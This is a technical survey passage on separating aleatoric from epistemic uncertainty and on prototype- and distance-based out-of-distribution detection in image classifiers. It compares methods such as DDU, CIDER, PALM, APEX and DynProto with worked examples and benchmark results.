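The ratio alone would classify the airplane as ambiguous, so the order of the tests matters. The earliest rules with both kinds of rejection checked distance first and looked for ambiguity only among the inputs that passed. Le Capitaine and Frélicot propose a single-threshold rule that can return no class, one class or several, so it could label the halfway picture "cat or dog".

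### One score in DUQ, two in DDU

DUQ's only score is the similarity to the closest prototype, and both kinds of uncertainty lower it. Suppose two DUQ prototypes differ by an average squared difference of 0.16 per entry. A digit halfway between them differs from each by 0.04. If we ignore the class matrices and use DUQ's usual length scale of 0.1, the digit's similarity to both is $\exp(-2)$, or 0.14. An unfamiliar picture that differs by 0.04 from its closest prototype and by more from the others also scores 0.14. Mukhoti and colleagues make this objection to DUQ, arguing that an ambiguous input seems far from both of its classes because the kernel decays exponentially.

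DUQ's loss partly counteracts this. If identical pictures are labelled "3" half the time and "8" the other half, the loss is lowest when both similarities equal 0.5. To reach that value, the network has to place the two prototypes close together. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this on two overlapping clouds of points, and DUQ became less certain where the clouds overlapped. But a maximum similarity of 0.5 could also come from a mildly unfamiliar input, and they acknowledge having had no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

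DDU uses the density of an input's embedding for epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of its softmax probabilities for aleatoric uncertainty. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log 2$, about 0.693, when two classes have half each. It separates clear inputs from ambiguous ones when the density is high, but means little at low density, because networks trained on the same data can give the same unfamiliar input high, low or intermediate entropy.

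Density and softmax entropy cannot replace each other. In the experiment with deliberately ambiguous digits, density could not pick out the ambiguous digits because their densities overlapped with those of the clear ones. Class probabilities derived from DDU's Gaussians may also be a poor substitute for the softmax layer's. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a model with one Gaussian per class may be unable to both describe where the embeddings lie and give accurate class probabilities. In their synthetic example, such a model classified an ambiguous point with complete certainty.

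Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty makes active learning less effective. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool of about 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Each method started with 20 labeled digits and repeatedly requested labels for the five it rated most uncertain. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels when the score was density (DDU), but peaked at 50% when it was softmax entropy, which also rises for ambiguous digits. DUQ also did much worse than DDU, as expected of a score that mixes the two kinds.

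### The entropy decomposition

DDU's division of labor rests on a formal definition that involves no distances. It considers a range of networks that fit the training data $D$, each with its own parameters $\omega$. In practice, these are often the members of an ensemble. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[Y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\omega \mid D)}\big[H[Y \mid x, \omega]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[Y; \omega \mid x, D]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

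The first part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The second is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which measures how much someone would learn about the label by finding out which network is right. It is zero when all the networks make the same prediction. For two equally plausible networks, the decomposition gives:

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
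|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty, but for opposite reasons. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares them to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses and doctors who all say they cannot make one.

A distance computed from a single network differs from mutual information. With one fixed set of parameters, there are no other predictions to disagree with, so the mutual information is zero for every input, whether its squared distance to the closest prototype is 1 or 52. Mukhoti and colleagues defend distance and density as proxies for epistemic uncertainty. They argue that distance behaves as epistemic uncertainty should, because it is high for an input unlike the training examples and drops once that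 input joins the training set.

This is plainly true of a classifier that stores every example, since a newly added example becomes its own nearest neighbor. It is less true of a classifier that compares examples with class averages. Adding one unusual cat to 999 ordinary ones moves the average only a thousandth of the way toward it, so its distance from the average hardly changes unless retraining also changes the embedding.

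A calculation shows when distance and mutual information agree. Suppose each prototype in the pet classifier is the average of only four photos, whose entries vary around the true class mean with a standard deviation of 1. Each entry of the prototype has a standard error of 0.5, so many slightly different pairs of prototypes are plausible. Each pair gives its own softmax probabilities, computed from the negative squared distances. The calculation uses the earlier inputs and a picture of a boat at (10, −5).

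| Input | Squared distance to closest prototype | Plausible pairs that favor "dog" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Airplane | 52 | 28% | 0.5 |
| Boat | 72 | almost none | almost 0 |

A small shift in a prototype changes its squared distance to a distant input far more than its squared distance to a nearby one. The airplane is almost equally far from both prototypes, so small shifts are enough to change its label. The boat is the furthest of the three inputs from the prototypes, but its mutual information is as low as the cat photo's because it lies well out on the cats' side, where every plausible pair of prototypes gives "cat".

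The two measures rise together if inputs move away from the training data in directions that favor no class, or more generally if plausible models disagree more as inputs become less like the training data. Neither condition always holds. Heiss and colleagues note that someone who knows the scores are a linear function of the input may be justified in making a confident prediction well outside the training data.

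### Prototypes with a spread

Vadillo and colleagues built this kind of variation into a classifier called Prob-PSENN. It gives each class a Gaussian distribution over possible prototypes, in a space that has 40 dimensions in the main experiments. To classify a picture, it draws several sets of prototypes, computes softmax probabilities from the negative squared distances to each set, and averages the probabilities. Because the probabilities can differ from set to set, the mutual information is no longer necessarily zero, and they use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

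For the explanation, which consists of the prototypes that an input resembles, they define both kinds of uncertainty differently. Aleatoric uncertainty is the overlap between the input's range of distances to the predicted class and its range of distances to the closest rival. Epistemic uncertainty is based on the average distance $\bar\delta$ to the predicted class, $i^*$:

$$U_E(x) = P\big(\bar\delta_{x', i^*} \le \bar\delta_{x, i^*}\big)$$

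Here $x'$ is a random training example of that class. A value of 0.99 means the input is at least as far out as 99% of those examples. "Epistemic" uncertainty thus refers to two quantities in one model, and they can conflict. For the boat, epistemic uncertainty would be almost zero in the model's prediction but high in its explanation.

When Vadillo and colleagues trained the model on handwritten digits and gave it pictures of clothing or Japanese characters, $U_E$ was very high for almost all of them. $U_E$ was also high for difficult inputs from familiar classes. A model trained on the Japanese characters rejected 11% of ordinary test characters at a threshold of 0.99, which raised its accuracy from 96.6% to 99.5%. An older prototype network with fixed prototypes mislabeled 51% of the rejected characters and 4% of the rest. None of these characters belonged to a new class, so a large distance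 can also accompany errors on familiar classes.

The mutual information in Prob-PSENN probably doesn't measure ignorance. One term in the training loss pushes each class's prototype distribution to match the distribution of that class's embeddings, so the spread mainly reflects how varied the class is. For example, people write the digit 7 in several ways, and more training examples would not remove that variation. In the pet calculation, by contrast, the spread came from having only four photos and would shrink with more. Vadillo and colleagues list as future work a Bayesian treatment of the prototypes, which could represent that second kind of spread. They also found it hard to model the prototype distributions in high-dimensional spaces.

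### Does more data make the uncertainty disappear?

Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. As a model sees more in-distribution data, the range of plausible parameters narrows. With unlimited data it shrinks to a single setting, and the mutual information is zero for every input. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure of being OOD, no input would then be OOD. But a cat-and-dog classifier trained on unlimited photos of pets can still receive a photo of an airplane, so Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty measures something other than whether an input is OOD.

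They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. It is a linear layer on top of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and they estimated a distribution over that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a model with a single set of weights.

In the pet calculation too, using 400 photos per class instead of four reduces the standard error from 0.5 to 0.05 and the airplane's mutual information from about 0.5 to about 0.002, but the airplane's squared distance stays at 52. Li and colleagues' argument about unlimited data therefore does not apply to distance, although their separate objections to distance do. For the same reason, distance cannot measure epistemic uncertainty if the term means the uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove.

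Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes that definition with a small example. Each input has one feature, $X$, which is 0 or 1. A single fair coin toss, hidden from the model, sets a bit $J$. At $X = 0$, each label is a new coin toss, independent of $J$. At $X = 1$, the label always equals $J$. The training data all come from $X = 0$, and the model must predict the label at $X = 1$.

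The training data contain no information about $J$, so the best prediction is 50/50 however many examples there are. Knowing $J$ would determine the label, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The mutual information stays at $\log 2$ as more such data are added, but a single labeled example from $X = 1$ reduces it to zero.

Young concludes that two common assumptions about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. All of the uncertainty here is epistemic if epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information, but none of it is if epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove. Young therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty from two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. More data from the same source removes the "sample-reducible" kind, while removing the "mechanism-reducible" kind requires data from a different source.

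The example also works if $X = 1$ is rare in training rather than absent. If a share $\eta$ of training inputs comes from $X = 1$, the expected mutual information after $n$ examples is $(1-\eta)^n \log 2$, because the mutual information stays at $\log 2$ until the first such input arrives and then drops to zero. With one input in a thousand from $X = 1$, the expected value is 0.63 after 100 examples, 0.25 after 1,000 and 0.005 after 5,000. A model with a finite training set can therefore be almost as uncertain about a rare kind of input as if that kind never occurred.

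This shows that Li and colleagues' premise does not hold in general. Unlimited in-distribution data narrow the parameters to one setting only if the data carry information about everything the parameters control. The data did in Li and colleagues' experiment, because a linear layer uses the same weights for every input, so ordinary pictures also fix its predictions for strange ones. In Young's example, $J$ affects only the labels at $X = 1$, so data from $X = 0$ cannot determine it. Which case a real network resembles depends on how freely its behavior can vary away from the data.

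Li and colleagues' conclusion still holds, however. Suppose the label at $X = 1$ were always 1, whatever the value of $J$, and the model predicted this with certainty. The mutual information at $X = 1$ would then be zero, although no training input had $X = 1$. Mutual information measures uncertainty about the label, and an input can come from a new source without making the label uncertain.

Young's results also cast doubt on estimating epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble. In a noisier version of the example, the true mutual information was 0.368. Young trained ensembles of eight networks across many random draws of the problem, so that each network learned the prediction that worked best on average across them. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight had converged on the same 50/50 prediction. Young shows that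 in a linear model with more parameters than training examples, the disagreement instead depends on how widely the starting weights varied, which the developer chooses.

When an input is far from every prototype, the right response to a low score depends on Young's distinction. The airplane and a photo of a hairless cat are both far from the pet classifier's prototypes, and more photos of furry cats and dogs would help with neither. A labeled photo of a hairless cat might resolve the uncertainty about the cat, which makes that uncertainty mechanism-reducible. The airplane needs a new class as well as new data, and neither would help with the hopelessly blurred photo from earlier. The distance is large in all three cases, so it can be a sign that more of the same data will not help, but it cannot be used to determine what would.

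### The proposal to drop the two terms

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that such disputes arise because there are too few terms for all the things researchers want to measure. Some papers define epistemic uncertainty by density, as Mukhoti and colleagues do, and others by information or variance. The paper proposes starting from a decision and its possible losses, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under the model's own probabilities. If the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, this is the variance. If the task is to give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, it is the entropy.

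The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss as new data arrive. It depends on how the data will be collected, so the same prediction can have a large reducible part under one plan and none under another. This agrees with Young's example, where all of the reduction comes from sampling at $X = 1$ and none from sampling at $X = 0$. On this view, the mutual information only estimates the reduction that unlimited new data would bring. The paper finds that this estimate can be poor for models trained on little data, even very simple ones.

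When applied to abstention with fixed losses for a wrong label and a rejection, the proposal reduces to Chow's rule. It therefore takes the model's probabilities as given, even when low similarity is a reason to doubt them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that a model's beliefs may not match reality and says they must be tested against outside data before anyone relies on them.

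### Separating the two in practice

Even researchers who distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty have trouble measuring them separately. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods, including ensembles, that produce a range of predictions for each input. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both put the inputs in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

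Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet and so less familiar. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. The methods themselves cause the rest of the correlation, so in practice the two parts of the decomposition largely give the same information.

Mucsányi and colleagues measured true ambiguity by how much people disagreed when labeling the same picture. For almost all methods, the correlation with this disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46, but for the Mahalanobis distance it was about zero. Pictures that people found ambiguous did not tend to lie further from the class averages, so this detector seems to avoid the confusion that Mukhoti and colleagues criticized in DUQ. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty scores of an ordinary softmax network.

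The distance must also detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, because even a random number would have a low correlation with ambiguity. The evidence for this is weaker. Mucsányi and colleagues tested it by mixing ordinary ImageNet pictures with corrupted ones, a form of covariate shift. The Mahalanobis detector did best, but it was the only method trained with corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage vanished when the corruptions were one level stronger. DDU, which relies on similar distances, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

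Using OOD detection as the test also assumes one side of the dispute is right. Hofman and colleagues describe it as the most common stand-in for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that this uncertainty should be highest for inputs from a source the model wasn't trained on. If Li and colleagues are right that doubt about a label differs from the origin of an input, a score could do well on this test without measuring epistemic uncertainty about the label. In the pet calculation, the boat would have a high distance but low mutual information, because all the plausible models agree on its label. The benchmark would still rate distance as the better measure of epistemic uncertainty.

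## How well prototype similarity detects unfamiliar inputs, compared with other scores

Low similarity is a useful warning only if unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones. It also has to perform well against simpler scores that need no prototypes. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that mix ordinary test images with images from other datasets and compare detectors by AUROC or FPR95.

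### What the detectors measure

OOD detectors fall into four rough families:

| Family | Examples | What the score uses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Highest softmax probability, energy | Class scores | Only the trained classifier |
| Distance | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbors | Embedding | Class averages and a covariance matrix, or every training embedding |
| Density | DDU | Embedding | A distribution fitted to the training embeddings |
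| Training on outliers | Outlier exposure, NPOS | Any of the above, after extra training | Real or artificial outliers |

The highest softmax probability is the usual baseline. Energy uses the same class scores $s_k$ without normalizing them:

$$\text{energy score}(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(s_k(x))$$

Softmax gives the top class a probability of 98% whether the two class scores are 4 and 0 or 14 and 10. The energy score is about 4 in the first case and 14 in the second, so it preserves information about the size of the class scores that softmax removes.

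In a prototype classifier, energy is closely related to maximum similarity. If each class score is $s_k = -d_k^2/2$, then $\exp(s_k)$ is the kernel similarity $K_k$, and the energy score is the logarithm of the total similarity. In the earlier three-prototype example, the clear match has an energy score of −0.08, and the input that matches nothing scores −8.8. By contrast, an ordinary classifier computes its scores as weighted sums of features, so an input far from the training data can still have a high energy score.

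Distance methods assume that out-of-distribution inputs lie relatively far from the training data in the feature space (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). Density methods also assume this, but they model how the training data are distributed as well. Training on outliers changes the network itself, so it can be combined with any score.

### From class means to nearest neighbors

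*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that can label an input "unknown". It compares an input's whole list of class scores with the average list for each class. An image of a hammerhead shark usually gets high scores for other sharks and low scores for baseballs, so an unusual pattern of scores can reveal an unfamiliar input even when the top score is high.

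For each class, OpenMax averages the score lists of the correctly classified training pictures and measures each picture's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the experiments). The curve gives the probability $F_k(d_k)$ that an input at distance $d_k$ is an outlier for class $k$. For the ten highest-scoring classes, OpenMax moves part of the score to an extra "unknown" class:

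$$\hat{s}_k = s_k\,(1 - r_k F_k(d_k)), \qquad \hat{s}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k s_k\, r_k F_k(d_k)$$

The factor $r_k$ falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth. Suppose an airplane scores 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" but is certainly an outlier for cats. If we ignore the adjustment to the dog score, the cat score drops to 0.6 and "unknown" gets the 5.4 removed from it. Softmax then gives "unknown" 98%, whereas with the original scores it would have given "cat" 99%.

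Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, 15,000 pictures from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that networks confidently mislabel. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with a threshold. Half of the unfamiliar inputs were fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting, so the result is weaker evidence about natural pictures. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject close variants of known classes, such as another kind of shark.

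In 2018, Lee and colleagues measured distance in the embedding instead of in the class scores, and replaced OpenMax's separate curves with one covariance matrix for all classes. These changes did not make distance clearly better than output scores. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared detectors on an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over five OOD sets, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 80%, against 84% for the highest softmax probability and 71% for energy. It beat energy only on the set of texture images.

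Sun and colleagues then replaced class averages with the nearest-neighbor distance described earlier, which requires no assumptions about the shape of a class. Approximate searches take milliseconds even with billions of stored pictures.

Both detectors work better with supervised contrastive training (SupCon), which moves the features of same-class pictures closer together and those of different classes farther apart. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, SupCon lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 to 67%, and the nearest-neighbor detector reached 60% on the same features. Nearly all of that difference came from LSUN, a set of scenes, where the nearest-neighbor detector's FPR95 was 49% and the Mahalanobis detector's was 79%. The nearest-neighbor detector did worse on house numbers, at 39% compared with 31%.

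### Training prototypes to spread out

SupCon is designed to separate known classes from one another, which may leave little room between them for unfamiliar inputs. Ming and colleagues addressed this with CIDER, which scales every embedding to length 1, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere. Each class has one prototype $\mu_c$, a moving average of its embeddings. The first part of the loss draws pictures toward their own prototype, and the second pushes the prototypes apart:

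$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \log \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\exp(\mu_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau)$$

$C$ is the number of classes, and $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Two prototypes with a cosine similarity of 0.5 add $\exp(5)$, or about 148, to the inner sum of $L_{\text{dis}}$, while two at right angles add only 1, so $L_{\text{dis}}$ acts mainly on prototypes that are close together.

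Ming and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to land between known classes, as a fox might land between cats and dogs. If the cat and dog prototypes are 60 degrees apart, a fox halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. With the prototypes 90 degrees apart, the fox is 45 degrees from each, provided it stays halfway.

They measured this directly on CIFAR-10, by comparing how far OOD and familiar pictures were from their closest prototypes:

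| Training | Average angle between prototypes | Extra angle for CIFAR-100 pictures | Extra angle for house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67° | 7° | 11° |
| SupCon | 76° | 24° | 38° |
| CIDER | 88° | 31° | 52° |

These angles are good evidence that maximum similarity is informative about whether an input is unfamiliar, and that training can make it much more informative. The gap is smaller for CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10, than for house numbers.

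However, the dispersion loss did not help on every dataset. In a test on CIFAR-100, adding it raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.877, mostly because the AUROC on LSUN rose from 0.858 to 0.963. On Places365, another collection of scenes, the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.734.

*Equidistant Hyperspherical Prototypes Improve Uncertainty Quantification* fixes prototypes at equal distances on the sphere to leave as much room as possible for unknown concepts. Ten such prototypes, one for each CIFAR-10 class, would be 96 degrees apart, so CIDER's average of 88 degrees is close to the limit.

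### What one prototype per class leaves out

With a single prototype per class, an unfamiliar object can score higher than the class's own members, as the earlier example of long-haired and short-haired cats shows. If the two clumps are tight and at right angles on the sphere, every cat has a similarity of 0.71 to their average, while an unfamiliar object halfway between the clumps has a similarity of 1. If each clump has its own prototype, the cats have a similarity of 1 to their nearest prototype and the object has 0.71.

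Bendale and Boult considered this problem in 2015. They argued that one average might be enough for OpenMax because a shark seen from the front and one seen from the side should both get high scores for related classes. Nine years later, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some familiar CIFAR-100 pictures had almost no similarity to their own class's CIDER prototype. Their method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes and trains as follows:

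1. Give every class six random prototypes of length 1.
2. Take a batch of training pictures. Compute each picture's embedding, then project it to a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers and scale that to length 1.
3. Compare each picture with the six prototypes of its own class, and divide its weight among them according to similarity. For class $c$, the table of weights is

$$W^c = \text{diag}(u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(P^c)^\top Z^c}{\epsilon}\right)\text{diag}(v),$$

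   where $P^c$ holds the prototypes and $Z^c$ the pictures' vectors. The factors $u$ and $v$ rescale the rows and columns so that every prototype gets an equal share, which prevents one prototype from taking all the pictures.
4. For each picture, keep the five largest weights and set the sixth to zero.
5. Move each prototype slightly toward the weighted sum of its pictures, keeping 99.9% of its old value, and scale it back to length 1.
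6. Adjust the network to bring pictures closer to their assigned prototypes and further from those of other classes. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.
7. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, PALM had an FPR95 of 28%, against 41% for CIDER. One prototype per class gave worse results than several. Without the second loss, PALM's FPR95 was 34%, still below CIDER's. PALM was very sensitive to the temperature $\tau$, with its FPR95 rising from 28% at the default of 0.1 to 50% at 0.05 and 53% at 0.2.

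PALM's six prototypes help shape the features during training, but the detector does not compare inputs with them. Instead, Lu and colleagues score inputs by the Mahalanobis distance in the original embedding, before the projection to the sphere. CIDER also does not use its prototypes for the final score, which is based on nearest neighbors.

A prototype can also have a spread, which lets it represent variety. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes Gaussian prototypes, which have a mean and a covariance matrix and measure similarity by probability density. If the covariance is very small, similarity may be low for any input that isn't almost exactly at the mean, so even familiar inputs would seem to match nothing. *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (2023) uses Gaussian prototypes in part-based models like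 ProtoPNet. It argues that single points represent too little to detect OOD inputs, and reports better detection than earlier models on datasets of birds, cars, dogs and pets.

### Adapting the number of prototypes

PALM gives a fairly uniform class, such as apples, as many prototypes as a more varied one. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this wastes prototypes on some classes and causes collisions between others. In the PALM model they trained, 55 of the 600 prototypes had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to a prototype of another class. The collisions mostly involved similar classes, such as leopards and tigers or roses and tulips.

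Their method, APEX, sets the number of prototypes before training. It computes features of the training pictures with DINOv2, a large pretrained network, and fits mixtures of one or more Gaussians to each class. It then chooses the number $k$ that minimizes the Bayesian information criterion:

$$N_k \ln n_c - 2\ln \hat{L}_k$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of parameters in the mixture, $n_c$ is the number of training pictures, and $\hat{L}_k$ measures how well the mixture fits those pictures. Extra prototypes have to improve the fit enough to justify their extra parameters. Training then works much as it does in PALM.

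APEX also changes the score. During training, it rates each prototype by how similar it is to its own pictures and how far it is from other classes' prototypes. It combines these ratings into a confidence for each class and divides the class's Mahalanobis distance by $1 + 0.5 \times \text{confidence}$, so an input seems more familiar if the nearby class has good prototypes. A class also gets a higher confidence if it has more prototypes of the same quality, which makes the score somewhat more lenient for varied classes.

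The evidence that APEX improves on PALM is weak. Peng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.3% for APEX on CIFAR-100, against 33.4% for the PALM model they trained, but Lu and colleagues had reported 28.0% for PALM. With the chosen cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.99, APEX has no prototype collisions, but its closest pair of prototypes still has a similarity of 0.987.

Another test suggests that matching the number of prototypes to the class matters little. When Peng and colleagues shuffled the numbers among the classes at random, the FPR95 rose only from 30.1% to 30.8%, less than the variation between runs. (Both figures are for a version without the new score.)

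### Whether gains come from the score or the training

Ming and colleagues and Lu and colleagues each tried both distance scores on their features. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the average FPR95 was:

| Training | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | – |
| SupCon | 67% | 60% |
| CIDER | 44% | 47% |
| PALM | 28% | 30% |

The training method affects detection far more than the choice of score. Training with PALM instead of SupCon lowers the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 by 39 percentage points, while changing the score on any one network's features changes it by at most seven. Nearest neighbors do better on SupCon features, but the Mahalanobis distance does slightly better on CIDER and PALM features, possibly because those two methods produce tighter classes that an average represents well.

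A new score's apparent improvement can also come mostly from the existing score it modifies. Peng and colleagues lowered CIDER's FPR95 from 47.0% to 43.4% by replacing its nearest-neighbor score with a modified Mahalanobis distance, but Ming and colleagues had already reached 44.4% with the plain Mahalanobis distance.

Longer training may account for part of the difference in the table, because Lu and colleagues trained PALM for 500 passes through the data and ordinary networks for only 200. PALM's FPR95 also varied between runs, averaging 31% over three runs with a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

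Training on outliers can achieve similar gains, so good distance-based detection does not require prototype training. NPOS, which generates artificial outliers in the feature space during training, had an FPR95 of 32% in Lu and colleagues' comparison. On textures, its FPR95 was 25%, against 34% for PALM.

### Why near-OOD inputs remain difficult

The averages so far come from OOD sets that mostly look very different from CIFAR-100, such as house numbers and textures. The AUROCs below are listed separately for these sets and for a harder group of four near-OOD sets. All networks are ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-100.

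| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.723 | 0.753 |
| Energy | 0.749 | 0.826 |
| SupCon with Mahalanobis distance | 0.778 | 0.859 |
| SupCon with nearest neighbors | 0.790 | 0.861 |
| CIDER | 0.772 | 0.872 |
| PALM, as Peng and colleagues trained it | 0.798 | 0.925 |
| PALM, as Lu and colleagues reported it | 0.818 | 0.938 |
| APEX | 0.810 | 0.939 |

(Peng and colleagues give APEX's far-OOD average as 0.929, but their results for the five sets average 0.939.)

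Prototype training improves far-OOD detection much more than near-OOD detection, and the near-OOD gains depend heavily on one test set, ImageNet-RESIZE. PALM's AUROC was 0.950 on that set but 0.825 on ImageNet-FIX. Both sets contain ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR size, but by different methods, so PALM may partly be detecting traces of the shrinking.

The hardest of the four sets is CIFAR-10, which has different classes from the training data but the same kind of small picture. On that set, the highest softmax probability had the best AUROC in Lu and colleagues' comparison, at 0.763. Nearest neighbors scored 0.759, CIDER 0.733 and PALM 0.723.

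The OpenOOD benchmark shows the same pattern. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, PALM scored higher than softmax on far-OOD inputs (0.930 vs. 0.778) but lower on near-OOD inputs (0.769 vs. 0.803). With CIFAR-10 as the training data, PALM scored higher on both. This may be partly because CIFAR-100's 100 classes are more finely divided than CIFAR-10's ten, which leaves less room between them for a similar new class.

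Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute some failures of distance-based detection to unusual training examples. These detectors store a collection of training embeddings, called a feature bank. Most of the embeddings have typical values, but some have extreme ones, and a near-OOD input can be closer to an extreme embedding than in-distribution inputs are.

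For example, suppose one entry of the embedding is near 0 for most training pictures but 5 for an unusual one. A new ordinary picture has a value of 0, and a near-OOD picture has a value of 3. The unusual training picture is 5 away from the ordinary picture but only 2 away from the near-OOD one, so it makes the near-OOD picture look more familiar. A far-OOD picture with a value of 20 would still be far from all the training pictures.

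Their remedy is to clip every stored value to a range around the average, where a percentile of the training data sets the range. New inputs are not clipped. If the range in the example is −1 to 1, the unusual picture's value becomes 1, which is 1 away from the ordinary picture's value and 2 away from the near-OOD picture's value.

Liu and colleagues tested clipping on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It lowered the nearest-neighbor detector's FPR95 from 30.4% to about 24.8% on the near-OOD set, iNaturalist's plants and animals. Before clipping, the detector's FPR95 on textures, the far-OOD set, was 15.6%. Clipping helped a detector based on Mahalanobis distance much less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to that detector's stronger assumptions about the data, but averaging also dilutes extreme examples.

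Extreme training values are therefore only part of the explanation. Near-OOD inputs also share features with known classes, and Li and colleagues' oracle test suggests that no distance score can remove that overlap. The near-OOD and far-OOD labels are also applied inconsistently. Liu and colleagues classify iNaturalist as near-OOD, while Hofman and colleagues classify it as far-OOD.

### DynProto and prototypes of unfamiliar inputs

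In *DynProto*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) approach the near-OOD problem by storing prototypes of unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. They observed that OOD pictures a classifier assigns to the same class often resemble one another, so any that are easy to detect can help identify the harder ones.

DynProto needs no extra training. It first averages the training embeddings of each class into one known prototype and gives each class an empty cache, a small store for suspicious inputs. It then processes test pictures in batches of 512:

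1. Compute each picture's embedding $v$ and predicted class.
2. During the first five batches, use a simple detector, such as the highest softmax probability, to find suspicious pictures. The threshold is the score that 5% of training pictures fall below.
3. Put the embedding of each suspicious picture in the cache of its predicted class. Each cache holds 30 embeddings, and new ones replace the oldest.
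4. Group similar embeddings within each cache and average each group into an unknown prototype.
5. Score pictures by comparing their similarity to the known prototypes with their similarity to the unknown ones:

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} \exp(\cos(v, p_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} \exp(\cos(v, p_i)/\tau) + 5\sum_{j \in \text{unknown}} \exp(\cos(v, p_j)/\tau)}$$

6. After the first five batches, use this score to choose which pictures to store. For each batch, set the threshold that best splits the scores into two compact groups.

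This changes the meaning of a match. In an ordinary prototype classifier, an input looks unfamiliar if it is unlike every known class. DynProto can reject an input that closely matches a known class if it matches an unknown prototype even better. Suppose the pet classifier has already stored a wolf prototype. With invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$, three new pictures score as follows:

| Picture | Similarity to cat | Similarity to dog | Similarity to wolf | Score |
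|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Wolf | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Airplane | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.89 |

A plain similarity threshold might accept the wolf, which has a similarity of 0.8 to the dog prototype, but DynProto gives it a low score. However, the airplane gets a higher familiarity score than the dog, because it is slightly more similar to the pets than to the wolf, though it resembles neither. DynProto's score is a ratio, like softmax, so it can also be high when nothing matches. A wider variety of unknown prototypes makes this less likely, but also checking maximum similarity would catch the airplane.

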